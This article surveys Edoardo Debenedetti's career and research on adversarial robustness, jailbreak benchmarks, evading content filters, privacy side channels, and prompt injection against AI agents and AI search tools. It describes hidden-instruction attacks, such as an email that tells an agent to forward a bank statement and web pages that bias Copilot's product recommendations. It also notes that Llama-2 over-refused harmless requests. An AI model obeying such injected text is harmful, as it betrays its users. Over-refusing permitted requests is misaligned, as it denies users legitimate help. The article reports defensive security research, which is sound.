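# Edoardo Debenedetti's career and research, from adversarial robustness to the security of AI agents

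## Education, posts and collaborators

Edoardo Debenedetti is an Italian computer scientist who studies attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. He did his doctoral research at ETH Zurich under Florian Tramèr. His best-known work concerns the security of AI agents. He is first author on AgentDojo (2024), a test environment for attacks on agents and defences against them, and CaMeL (2025), a design that protects agents without relying on the model to resist an attack. Earlier, as a master's student at EPFL in Lausanne, he helped create RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by how well they withstand attacks.

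*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which Debenedetti co-wrote, deals with adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong, typically photographs that look untouched to a person but that a classifier mislabels. The difficulty of fooling a model depends on what the attacker may do, so researchers first define a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. *RobustBench* assumes an attacker who knows the model completely and accepts any wrong answer. On one common set of small test images, this attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

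His later papers are mostly about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. An LLM agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in data that an agent reads, meant to make the agent follow them as if they came from its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message, from a stranger, might tell the agent to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. If the agent forwards it, the attack has worked, even though the stranger never broke into the account and the user asked for nothing unusual.

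Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition on such attacks, link the danger to the growing use of agents in high-stakes settings, where they process external emails, documents and code repositories. The co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies, which suggests that concern about the problem is now widespread.

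### Turin, Shanghai and Lausanne

In an interview for EPFL's *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS* series, from around the turn of 2024, Debenedetti said he had spent his last three years of high school as a cadet at the Italian Navy's military school. He credited that experience with part of his interest in defence.

Debenedetti's profile on The Dots, a networking site whose members write their own entries, lists a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the Politecnico di Torino, with the full final mark of 110 out of 110. It also lists a second year spent entirely at Tongji University in Shanghai, on a full scholarship, but gives no dates. This self-written profile is the only evidence for the Turin degree, and it is weak evidence, though its entries agree with other records where they overlap. Debenedetti's GitHub page from February 2021 also mentions an exchange year in China and names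 the same host for a later internship.

Debenedetti also did a software engineering internship at Reply, an Italian IT consultancy. There he used IBM's Watson Assistant to build a chatbot that answered questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He wrote programs to automate office work too, one of which cut the time a task took by 88%.

He then took a master's in computer science at EPFL, concentrating on the overlap of machine learning, security and privacy. In Carmela Troncoso's SPRING Lab, he worked on a research project about countering deepfakes with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. He told EPFL that he was proudest of RobustBench, a semester project, because researchers in his field still used it two years later, which he called "a very long time" in machine learning.

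The interview dates the work on RobustBench to 2021, but the preprint is from October 2020, so he may have been thinking of the conference version. He also recalled a semester-project paper that a conference initially rejected and that improved a good deal thanks to reviewers' comments. He did not name the paper, but it could be RobustBench, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021.

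Between 2020 and 2021, while still a master's student, Debenedetti was a research intern at the Cyber-Defence (CYD) Campus, a research centre of armasuisse, the Swiss armed forces' procurement agency. Mathias Humbert hosted and supervised him. Debenedetti worked on machine unlearning, which aims to protect privacy by making a trained model efficiently forget chosen training examples. The Campus launched its fellowship programme at about that time, and Debenedetti, who was already thinking of a doctorate in Switzerland, kept it in mind.

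After leaving Lausanne, Debenedetti published another paper on work he had done there. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) showed how to train a newer type of image model to withstand adversarial examples. The paper lists his affiliation as ETH Zurich, with a footnote stating that he did the work as a master's student at EPFL. Both co-authors were at Princeton. The three thank Tramèr and Maksym Andriushchenko, a colleague from RobustBench, among others, for comments.

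### The doctorate in Zurich

Debenedetti almost certainly began his doctorate in 2022, though the month is unclear. The vision transformer paper already lists his ETH affiliation, and EPFL introduced him as a second-year doctoral student around the turn of 2024. Tramèr also became an assistant professor in 2022, according to his curriculum vitae, so Debenedetti joined a group that was just starting. Tramèr had earned two degrees at EPFL and a doctorate at Stanford, then spent a year as visiting faculty at Google Brain.

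The group is called the Secure and Private AI Lab, or SPY Lab. Its members describe their approach as adversarial, meaning that they design attacks to probe a system's worst-case performance, in order to understand the system and make it safer. The lab was a natural fit for Debenedetti, who had worked on RobustBench, which tests claims about a model's robustness by attacking the model as hard as possible.

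Soon after starting, Debenedetti applied for and won a CYD Doctoral Fellowship. Through it he met researchers at the Campus, and it paid for his travel to conferences even when he had no paper there. He told EPFL that he expected the fellowship to give him more independence.

The project he described for it was on machine learning security and privacy "under a real-world lens". He said that deployed systems with millions of users already had access to those users' data and "will soon be able to act on their behalf". He wanted to identify the risks to users and find ways to prevent or at least soften attacks. This is close to a description of LLM agents, and he gave it some months before AgentDojo appeared. His doctoral papers up to then had dealt with other targets, such as classifiers that block unwanted content and the components that surround a model in a finished product.

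In 2024, his busiest year on record, Debenedetti was first or joint first author of five conference papers, including AgentDojo, according to Tramèr's list of publications.

### Google, Meta and the AI Sequrity Company

Debenedetti also worked in industry during his doctorate. The notice for his talk *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, on the website of MIT's computer science laboratory, describes him as a fourth-year doctoral student who was then a Research Scientist Intern at Meta and had "recently" been a Student Researcher at Google. The paper of the same title dates from May 2025, and he had another job by March 2026, so the Meta internship probably fell in 2025 or at the very start of 2026, after the Google post.

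CaMeL may well have resulted from his time at Google. Its first version appeared in March 2025, and its second author, Ilia Shumailov, had been a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another co-author, Andreas Terzis, had hosted Tramèr at Google Brain a few years earlier.

Shumailov then left to start the AI Sequrity Company. He wrote on his website in October 2025 that he was building it "to secure AI of the future". By March 2026, Debenedetti's website listed him as a Research Scientist there who was "also wrapping up" his doctorate.

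Sequrity sold protection against prompt injection, using an idea close to CaMeL's. Customers could add the product to an application with a few lines of code and run it on their own machines. Part of the company's pitch was that customers should not trust a model's provider to enforce their security rules. Its team page lists six people: Shumailov, Yiren Zhao of Imperial College London, and four doctoral students, including Debenedetti.

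The company was "winding down" by June 2026, according to a notice on its website that thanked supporters and gave no reason. Shumailov had written of building it about eight months earlier.

Searches in early December 2026 found no doctoral thesis by Debenedetti, no defence date and no announcement of a new employer. He may still have finished the degree or taken another post. The last firm statement about his doctorate dates from March.

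| When | Study or post | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the master's, dates unknown | Bachelor's in computer engineering, Politecnico di Torino, including a year at Tongji University | The Dots; GitHub for the year in China |
| Date unknown | Software engineering intern, Reply | The Dots |
| Under way by 2020; end date unknown | Master's in computer science, EPFL | EPFL; GitHub |
| 2020–21 | Research intern, CYD Campus | EPFL; GitHub |
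| From 2022 (inferred) | Doctorate in the SPY Lab, ETH Zurich | Debenedetti and colleagues; EPFL |
| By the turn of 2024 | CYD Doctoral Fellowship | EPFL |
| Before the Meta internship | Student Researcher, Google | Debenedetti, talk notice |
| About 2025 (inferred) | Research Scientist Intern, Meta | Debenedetti, talk notice |
| By March 2026 | Research Scientist, AI Sequrity Company | Debenedetti, website |
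| By June 2026 | The company is winding down | Sequrity |

### Collaborators

Almost all of this research is collaborative. In machine learning, a paper's first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it; an asterisk marks authors who share first place. Some papers list authors alphabetically instead, so the order doesn't show who did what. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) uses alphabetical order and lists Debenedetti fourth of fourteen.

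His oldest collaborations began with RobustBench. Its four joint first authors were Francesco Croce of Tübingen, Andriushchenko and Debenedetti of EPFL, and Vikash Sehwag of Princeton. Prateek Mittal, also of Princeton, was one of the senior authors. Sehwag and Mittal then wrote the vision transformer paper with Debenedetti, and Sehwag wrote a 2024 workshop paper with him on whether more computing power is enough to make classifiers robust.

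Andriushchenko worked on that paper too. In the same year he and Debenedetti co-wrote a study of how far language models memorise copyrighted text, prompted by the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. They were also joint first authors, with Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, of JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Five of the eight people who made RobustBench were among the twelve who made JailbreakBench, so the move from images to language models involved much of the original team.

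Tramèr has been Debenedetti's main collaborator since 2022. ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists nine different papers by Debenedetti from 2023 to 2025, and Tramèr co-wrote seven of them. Debenedetti has also worked repeatedly with other members of the lab. Jie Zhang is second author of AgentDojo, and Javier Rando and Daniel Paleka shared first authorship with Debenedetti on a 2024 paper about a competition in attacking and defending language models.

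Debenedetti was building on Tramèr's work before he joined the lab for his doctorate. Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking other people's defences, had led a study of published defences against adversarial examples. They found that many still fell to attacks tailored to them, even when the defenders had tried such attacks themselves. Croce and colleagues cite this result as a reason for restricting which models RobustBench would accept.

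Debenedetti has written at least six papers with Carlini, starting in 2023 with one on fooling a classifier while being flagged as rarely as possible. Their subjects include leaks of private data and the economics of cyberattacks, and Tramèr is a co-author of all six. Shumailov also co-wrote one of the six, CaMeL, before he and Debenedetti worked together at the AI Sequrity Company.

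## Measuring and improving the robustness of models

A model's robustness is its ability to keep giving correct answers when an attacker may change its input. For image classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly speaking, an image counts only if no permitted change to it would fool the model. Let $f(x)_c$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $c$ for an image $x$, let $y$ be the correct class, and let $\Delta$ be the set of changes that the threat model permits. An attack on $x$ succeeds if it finds a change $\delta$ in $\Delta$ for which

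$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y,$$

which means that the highest score now goes to a wrong class.

Researchers cannot try every permitted change to an image, and computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Instead, they run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more images. Weak attacks therefore make a weak defence seem more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues describe a classifier in their own ranking whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A standard set of attacks reduced it to 18.5%, and a simple attack chosen for that model reduced it to 7.4%.

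Many of these errors arise because a defence makes the model's gradient useless. The gradient shows how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the strongest attacks usually follow it. A defence can, for instance, round the input so that small changes have no visible effect on the output. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, but the images that fool the model still exist, and a different attack can find them.

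### RobustBench

RobustBench, Debenedetti's semester project at EPFL, dealt with this by giving every model the same strong test. The organisers ran the test themselves rather than relying on developers' figures. They used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that run in sequence, each on the images the earlier ones failed on. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. None needs tuning, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

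The organisers also excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices while classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. These features tend to defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. The rule keeps out even good defences of these kinds, and Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the ranking. They thought reliable scores mattered more than openness, and promised to relax the rule once someone found a dependable standard test for such models.

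When a test is fixed, developers may build defences that work only against that test. RobustBench therefore accepted adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, from outsiders and listed the lowest accuracy anyone had found beside AutoAttack's figure. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on such submissions and received too few. RobustBench also added an automatic warning based on Square Attack, which has less information than the gradient attacks and so should rarely succeed where they fail. If it lowers a model's accuracy by more than a further 0.2%, the model's gradients are probably misleading and its score needs a closer look. At publication the warning marked one model, the one with the reported 52.4%.

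The version published at NeurIPS in 2021 covered more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 models for download. This collection let the organisers look for patterns across models. Several published defences had reported robustness far above what AutoAttack measured. Robust models were less accurate on ordinary images than standard ones, and most were underconfident, giving their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justified. The best entries all used variants of adversarial training. The paper's acknowledgements thank reviewers from "both rounds" of the conference's benchmark track for making its discussion of adaptive attacks more balanced. That makes it more likely that this was the rejected paper Debenedetti recalled.

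Critics have objected that tiny pixel changes poorly represent real attacks. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter doesn't need to hide the change, and can crop the picture, cover part of it or draw on it. Croce and colleagues largely agree. They call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They add that robust models are useful for other purposes, such as transfer to new tasks and making a model's decisions easier to interpret, and they also rank models on naturally occurring image damage. It is fair to call this robustness necessary, because an attacker who can change anything can also make a small change. But a high score is still little evidence of how a model would fare against the attackers a company would actually face.

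### Adversarial training for vision transformers

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the learning process. In symbols, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, or weights, $D$ for the source of the training images and $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. The inner maximum is the attacker's task: find the permitted change that does most harm. The outer minimum is the developer's: adjust the weights so that the average harm is as small as possible. In practice the computer approximates the attacker's part with a few steps along the gradient. Every step takes an extra pass forward and backward through the network, so training against a ten-step attack costs roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training.

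*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, which Debenedetti wrote with Sehwag and Mittal, started from the unexpected result that a vision transformer could beat a convolutional network after ordinary training but do worse after adversarial training. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches are relevant to one another. Convolutional networks, which are older, slide small filters across the image, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the transformer XCiT-S reached 82% accuracy after ordinary training, compared with 76% for the convolutional ResNet-50. After adversarial training, XCiT-S reached only 28.70% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 on the 255-point colour scale, compared with 35.51% for ResNet-50.

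Debenedetti and two colleagues suspected that the usual recipe for training transformers was poorly suited to adversarial training. Because transformers lack built-in assumptions about images, developers usually train them with heavy data augmentation. They alter the training images by blending two pictures, pasting part of one into another, erasing patches or applying random distortions. To test whether this also helps in adversarial training, the researchers ran an ablation, a series of experiments that change one ingredient at a time. They trained 32 models on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, mostly using a very small transformer. To save computing time, they scored the models with only the first of AutoAttack's four attacks.

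The comparison covered all sixteen combinations of four heavy augmentations. The small transformer reached 39.22% robust accuracy with none of them, compared with 35.38% with all four, and its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was about ten points higher. This went against earlier work on transformers, which had recommended phasing in heavy augmentation gradually. Two smaller changes also helped: starting training with weak attacks and strengthening them over the first passes through the data, and increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, to ten times its usual value.

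They then repeated the changes one by one on all of ImageNet, this time with the full AutoAttack.

| Training of XCiT-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| With attacks that start weak | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| With light augmentation as well | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| With larger weight decay as well | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation accounts for most of the gain. The largest transformer they trained reached 47.60% robust and 73.76% clean accuracy, which put it at the top of RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, ahead of the previous leader's 38.14% and 68.46%. At first, this model reached only 43.78% robust accuracy, less than a smaller one, because the single-step attack used in training was too weak for it. Switching to a two-step attack solved the problem.

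A high score can mean that the attack was too weak, so they also checked for that. Robust accuracy fell smoothly to about zero as they allowed larger changes to the images, as it should if the attack works. Of the 2,345 images that the model still classified correctly after AutoAttack's first two stages, the third stage fooled it on one and Square Attack on none. By RobustBench's reasoning, the gradients were probably reliable.

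Their explanation for the improvement concerns the attacks that the model meets during training. They compared a quick attack of $k$ steps with a much stronger one of 200 steps:

$$d_k = \frac{\ell_k - \ell_{200}}{\ell_{200}},$$

where $\ell_k$ is the loss that the $k$-step attack causes. A value near zero means that the quick attack does almost as much harm as the strong one. For XCiT-S with the light recipe, even one step came close. For ResNet-50, and for XCiT-S with heavy augmentation, it fell further short. A model that learns from near-worst-case images should cope better with strong attacks later.

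This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation, because the experiments don't vary the strength of the quick attack while holding everything else fixed. The paper presents it as a potential explanation. It is also unclear why augmentation should weaken the attacks. The three researchers suggest that adversarial training already makes learning so hard that heavily altered images use up the network's capacity for little benefit.

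ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network about the same size as XCiT-S, reached 44.44% with the light recipe, ahead of the transformer's 41.78%, so the results do not show that transformers are the better design. With the usual recipe, ConvNeXt-T's training had collapsed. The recipe seems to matter more than the type of network, although it barely helped one of the four designs tested. Robust training still lowered clean accuracy. After ordinary training of the same length, the largest transformer had a clean accuracy of 82.65%, about nine points more than its robust version.

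In a further experiment, the researchers isolated the pixel changes that an attack had made to photographs, stretched them to full contrast and showed them to three ordinary classifiers. When the attack had targeted the robust transformer, the photograph's true class was among a classifier's top five guesses 40 to 50% of the time, compared with under 1% for a transformer without adversarial training. The attack had to alter meaningful shapes to fool the robust model, while changes that look like noise were enough to fool the other model.

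### The limits of computing power

Many of the best robust classifiers came from industrial laboratories with large computing budgets. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much further that approach could go. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, varying the network's size, the number of attack steps, the length of training and other choices. The work took more than ten thousand hours of GPU time. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation:

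$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%, while electricity use would grow almost ninefold. Models that also trained on a million artificially generated images improved faster with computation, so the paper recommends research on extra training data.

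The curve deserves some caution because it comes from one small dataset and has no confidence intervals. The best of the 320 models also reached only 60.14%, when the best published result was already 71%. The team rebuilt one published method as closely as they could and got 59.92%, against the 63.58% its inventors had reported. They took this as a sign that such methods are brittle, though an unnoticed difference in the code could also explain the gap.

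Later work achieved higher robustness by allocating computation differently. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a model trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, that reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A smaller model in the same study beat the previous record by about one percentage point with the same training budget and less than a third of the parameters. The limit that Debenedetti's team found was therefore partly due to their fixed supply of data. Their broader conclusion that scale alone is not a full solution has held up better, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarises the scaling studies of image models in the same way.

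These scores are now out of date. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The best robust model on ImageNet, a transformer, had 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, so it still failed on more than a third of test images under changes that people can hardly see. The best on CIFAR-10 had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Ordinary models reached clean accuracies of 91% on ImageNet and 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Some of the gap arises because robust models use older or smaller networks, but on ImageNet they still averaged 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same design. The newest model in the ranking dated from 2024, which could mean that progress had slowed or that researchers had turned to other problems.

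### JailbreakBench

By 2024, jailbreak research had the same problem that RobustBench had addressed for images. Each group measured success differently, and many kept their attack prompts secret, so results were not comparable. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) introduced a common test, with a public ranking built on RobustBench's code.

Images had been easier in one respect: a classifier's answer is right or wrong, and a program can check it. Whether a chatbot's reply amounts to harmful help is a matter of judgement. JailbreakBench defines an attack as a search for a prompt $P$ such that

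$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P),\,G) = \text{True},$$

where $G$ is a harmful goal and JUDGE is a program that decides whether the reply fulfils it. The results can be no better than the judge. To choose one, three experts labelled 200 attempted jailbreaks, and the team added 100 harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones. A simple search for set phrases agreed with the human verdict only 56% of the time. Llama Guard, a model made for screening such content, missed 61% of the harmful replies. Meta's Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts in 90.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 90.3%. The team chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it and keep a fixed copy, while OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time.

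The benchmark contains 100 harmful requests, a little over half of them new, in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests reveal which models appear safe because they refuse too much. Llama-2, an early open model from Meta, refused more than 60% of them.

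The first results again show that a model's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. One well-known automated method succeeded on 3% of the harmful requests with Llama-2 and 4% with GPT-4, so anyone who had tried only that method would have thought both models nearly safe. Another method, which combined a hand-written template with random search, succeeded on 90% with Llama-2 and 78% with GPT-4. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the figures don't show how robust current models are.

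The team also tested defences that wrap around a model. The best one, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, cut the stronger attack's success on GPT-4 from 78% to 10%. But these tests reused prompts written for the undefended models. Chao and colleagues say this may be the simplest kind of evaluation and that an attack tailored to the defence might do better. An attacker could therefore succeed at least 10% of the time, just as a classifier's true robustness is at most what AutoAttack measures.

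JailbreakBench is also looser than RobustBench in that it accepts any kind of attack or defence. It has no counterpart to AutoAttack, on the grounds that different defences call for different attacks. Instead, it stores successful prompts so that others can check and reuse them. Publishing these prompts carries a risk, so the team showed the material to leading AI companies before releasing it. They also argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the information, and that developers could train models on the prompts. Within two months of the first release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini team, were using parts of the benchmark.

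### AutoAdvExBench

Good robustness tests require attacks designed for each new defence, and few people have the skill to design them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work on their own. Debenedetti is the second of the paper's five authors, and it was presented in an oral session at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

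The subject is again image classifiers, which have a decade of published defences. The team started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of that code to run within a few hours, which left 46 papers with 51 working implementations. They also included 24 defences from a Google self-study course, where the defences had been rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

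An AI agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may change them, and sometimes the paper describing the defence. It must return altered images, and the defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy on them is less than half of its normal accuracy. Scoring needs no judge, and the task is real research work that human experts publish papers on. According to the paper introducing the test, breaking one of its implementations doesn't prove that the original defence fails, since the implementation may be simplified or use poor settings.

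Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. They then built an agent that worked through the task in four stages. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 75% of the course exercises and 13% of the real defences. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% and 21%. Most failures came early, while the agent was trying to get the researchers' untidy code to run in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain.

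Some of the defences already had published attacks, so a model might have memorised the answer during training. The researchers thought this mattered little at the time, because even giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results.

The figures are higher in the conference version, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost the same number of exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, a difference that the exercises alone would not have shown.

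Those figures date from mid-2025 and are very probably too low for today's agents. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, left to improve attacks on language models by trial and error, devised new attacks that outperformed all 30-plus existing methods in the comparison.

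## Attacks on the system around the model

RobustBench tests a classifier on its own, but in a finished product the classifier is only one part of the system. The company that runs it may filter the training data, screen what users send, block some of the answers and suspend accounts that break the rules. From 2023, Debenedetti spent much of his doctorate studying how the rest of the system changes the effort an attack takes and what it can reach, in keeping with the real-world focus of his CYD fellowship project.

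### Counting the queries that a filter catches

Attackers usually can't see inside a commercial image filter. They can only submit a picture and learn whether the filter accepts it. A decision-based attack uses only these accept-or-reject decisions, changing the picture and resubmitting it until a version close to the original gets through. The first such attack needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably. Later ones needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer, and their inventors counted every query equally.

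Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, objected that this is the wrong count for a security filter. Uploading a harmless photograph costs an attacker almost nothing, whereas uploading a picture that the filter recognises as banned can cost them the account. They wrote the attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

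where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that the filter flags as bad, $c_0$ the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. Existing attacks did badly by this measure. In a test on ImageNet, where a picture's original class stood in for banned content, 50 to 84% of their queries were flagged ones.

The eggs in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Attackers face a similar problem when they search between an accepted picture and the banned one for the point where the filter starts flagging. A binary search among 10,000 possible points takes about 13 queries, and the filter flags around half of them. Moving in small steps from the accepted side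 may take 10,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Allowing two flagged queries reduces the total to about 200.

Counting flagged queries instead of total queries changes which attack looks best. On ImageNet, the early OPT attack needed 9,731 queries in total, while the newer HopSkipJump needed 1,752. A version of OPT rebuilt around the egg method needed only 686 flagged queries, fewer than the 953 of the original HopSkipJump. OPT improves so much because it uses nearly all its queries to measure distances, the step that the egg method improves. HopSkipJump mostly checks which side of the boundary a random point lies on, and about half of those checks will always land on the wrong side.

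Avoiding flagged queries can require a very large number of ordinary ones. The stealthiest version of HopSkipJump, which measures distances as OPT does, avoided about 340 flagged queries per picture but added more than a million ordinary ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a flagged query cost over 3,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the true ratio was between 1,000 and 10,000. They concluded that attacks of this kind might not be worthwhile.

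The result was clearer for another attack, RayS, which the three researchers tried on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original version needed 172 flagged queries and their version 79, while the total number of queries rose from 225 to 311. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook did, the attacker needs about 12 accounts instead of 25. However, the changes to the pictures were noticeable, at four times the usual limit for small images. The cost formula also does not account for systems that detect suspicious runs of similar queries.

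### Privacy side channels

Detectors of that kind can leak information about other users. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues examined one that keeps a fingerprint of every submitted image and rejects any new image that is too similar. It compares images across all users because an attacker can open several accounts. Anyone can therefore submit a picture and learn from a rejection that someone else probably submitted it earlier. Debenedetti tried this with 2,000 small images, half of which the system had already received, and the method correctly identified which ones it had received.

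The paper calls this a privacy side channel, meaning a component around the model that reveals far more about the training data or users' queries than the model alone would. Besides query detectors, it finds side channels in training data filters, input preprocessing and output filters.

Some of these components undo a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

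$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the result would have been almost equally likely without the record. The term $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Suppose a company removes duplicates before training, as most developers of large models do. An attacker has planted ten pictures that each resemble one person's photograph but don't resemble one another. The filter keeps all ten if the photograph is absent, but drops them along with the photograph if it is present. The two training sets differ in ten records, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per record weakens to $10\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and ignoring $\delta$, the photograph could originally make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. The new limit is about 22,000 times, which offers almost no protection.

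In the experiment, the attacker planted 256 near-copies. When the training procedure had a proven $\varepsilon$ of 1, 1.5 or 3, the whole system's true $\varepsilon$ was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. The proof was sound, but it covered only the data left after filtering, and a valid guarantee for the whole system would also have to cover the filter.

Duplicate removal also helped attackers against models trained without such a guarantee. In Debenedetti's tests, the attacker planted a single mislabelled copy of a picture and checked whether the filter had removed it. This identified 98% of the pictures that had been in the training data, with one false alarm per 10,000 pictures that had not. Without duplicate removal, the best attack in the comparison found 6.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models memorise repeated data much more readily,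 which poses a greater everyday risk.

Output filters can leak data that a model has never seen. Some coding assistants block any output that matches their training data, so a blocked output is evidence that the text is in the data. In a simulation, the team added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to a filter's list without training the model on them. Their attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. They also used GitHub Copilot's filter to infer that the assistant's training data ended in October 2021.

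Several of these attacks would be hard to carry out in practice. Some require the attacker to plant training data or to know which filter the company uses, and reconstructing the full vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 took about 820 million queries. The Copilot result is the best evidence that the problem affects real products, since the team didn't know how that filter worked.

### Sellers and AI search

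An attacker may also be an ordinary business. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied web pages written to make an AI search tool favour one product. Many of the pages used prompt injection, with instructions in text too small or pale for a person to notice. Others addressed the model and praised the product, so a defence that blocks hidden instructions might not stop these pages.

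The researchers put up pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend a camera. When two comparable cameras were listed without an attack, Copilot recommended both every time. When one page carried an attack, that camera was 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as its rival, because Copilot recommended the rival less often. Against real cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, an attack raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

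Every seller has a reason to copy this. In a further test with four competing products, let $r_1(k)$ be the recommendation rate of a seller who attacks while $k$ of the other three do, and $r_0(k)$ the rate of one who doesn't. The results had the form

$$r_1(k) > r_0(k)\ \text{ for every } k, \qquad\text{but}\qquad r_1(3) < r_0(0).$$

Each of the four sellers did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but all four did worse when everyone attacked than when nobody did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When there were several attacks at once, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, used through the search engine Perplexity, often recommended nothing.

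The invented pages ranked too low to turn up in normal searches, so the researchers told the tools which website to search. A real seller would first have to reach the top results by ordinary means. In a partial check, the researchers hid a note on their own lab's GitHub page saying that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. The note influenced both Bing Copilot's and Perplexity's answers even to general questions about the lab.

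The dilemma also depends on attacks going unpunished. If a search company removed the pages it caught, honest sellers might do better, although Nestaas and colleagues point out that manipulation is hard to distinguish from persuasive advertising. They told the affected companies about the attacks in March 2024, and Microsoft began work on further protections. The measurements apply to the products as they were at that time.

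### The economics of AI-aided cyberattacks

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), by Carlini, Debenedetti and six colleagues, applies the same interest in costs to crime. It considers criminals who want money, rather than governments, and values an attack as

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim}) \times (\text{number of victims}) - (\text{cost of preparing the attack}).$$

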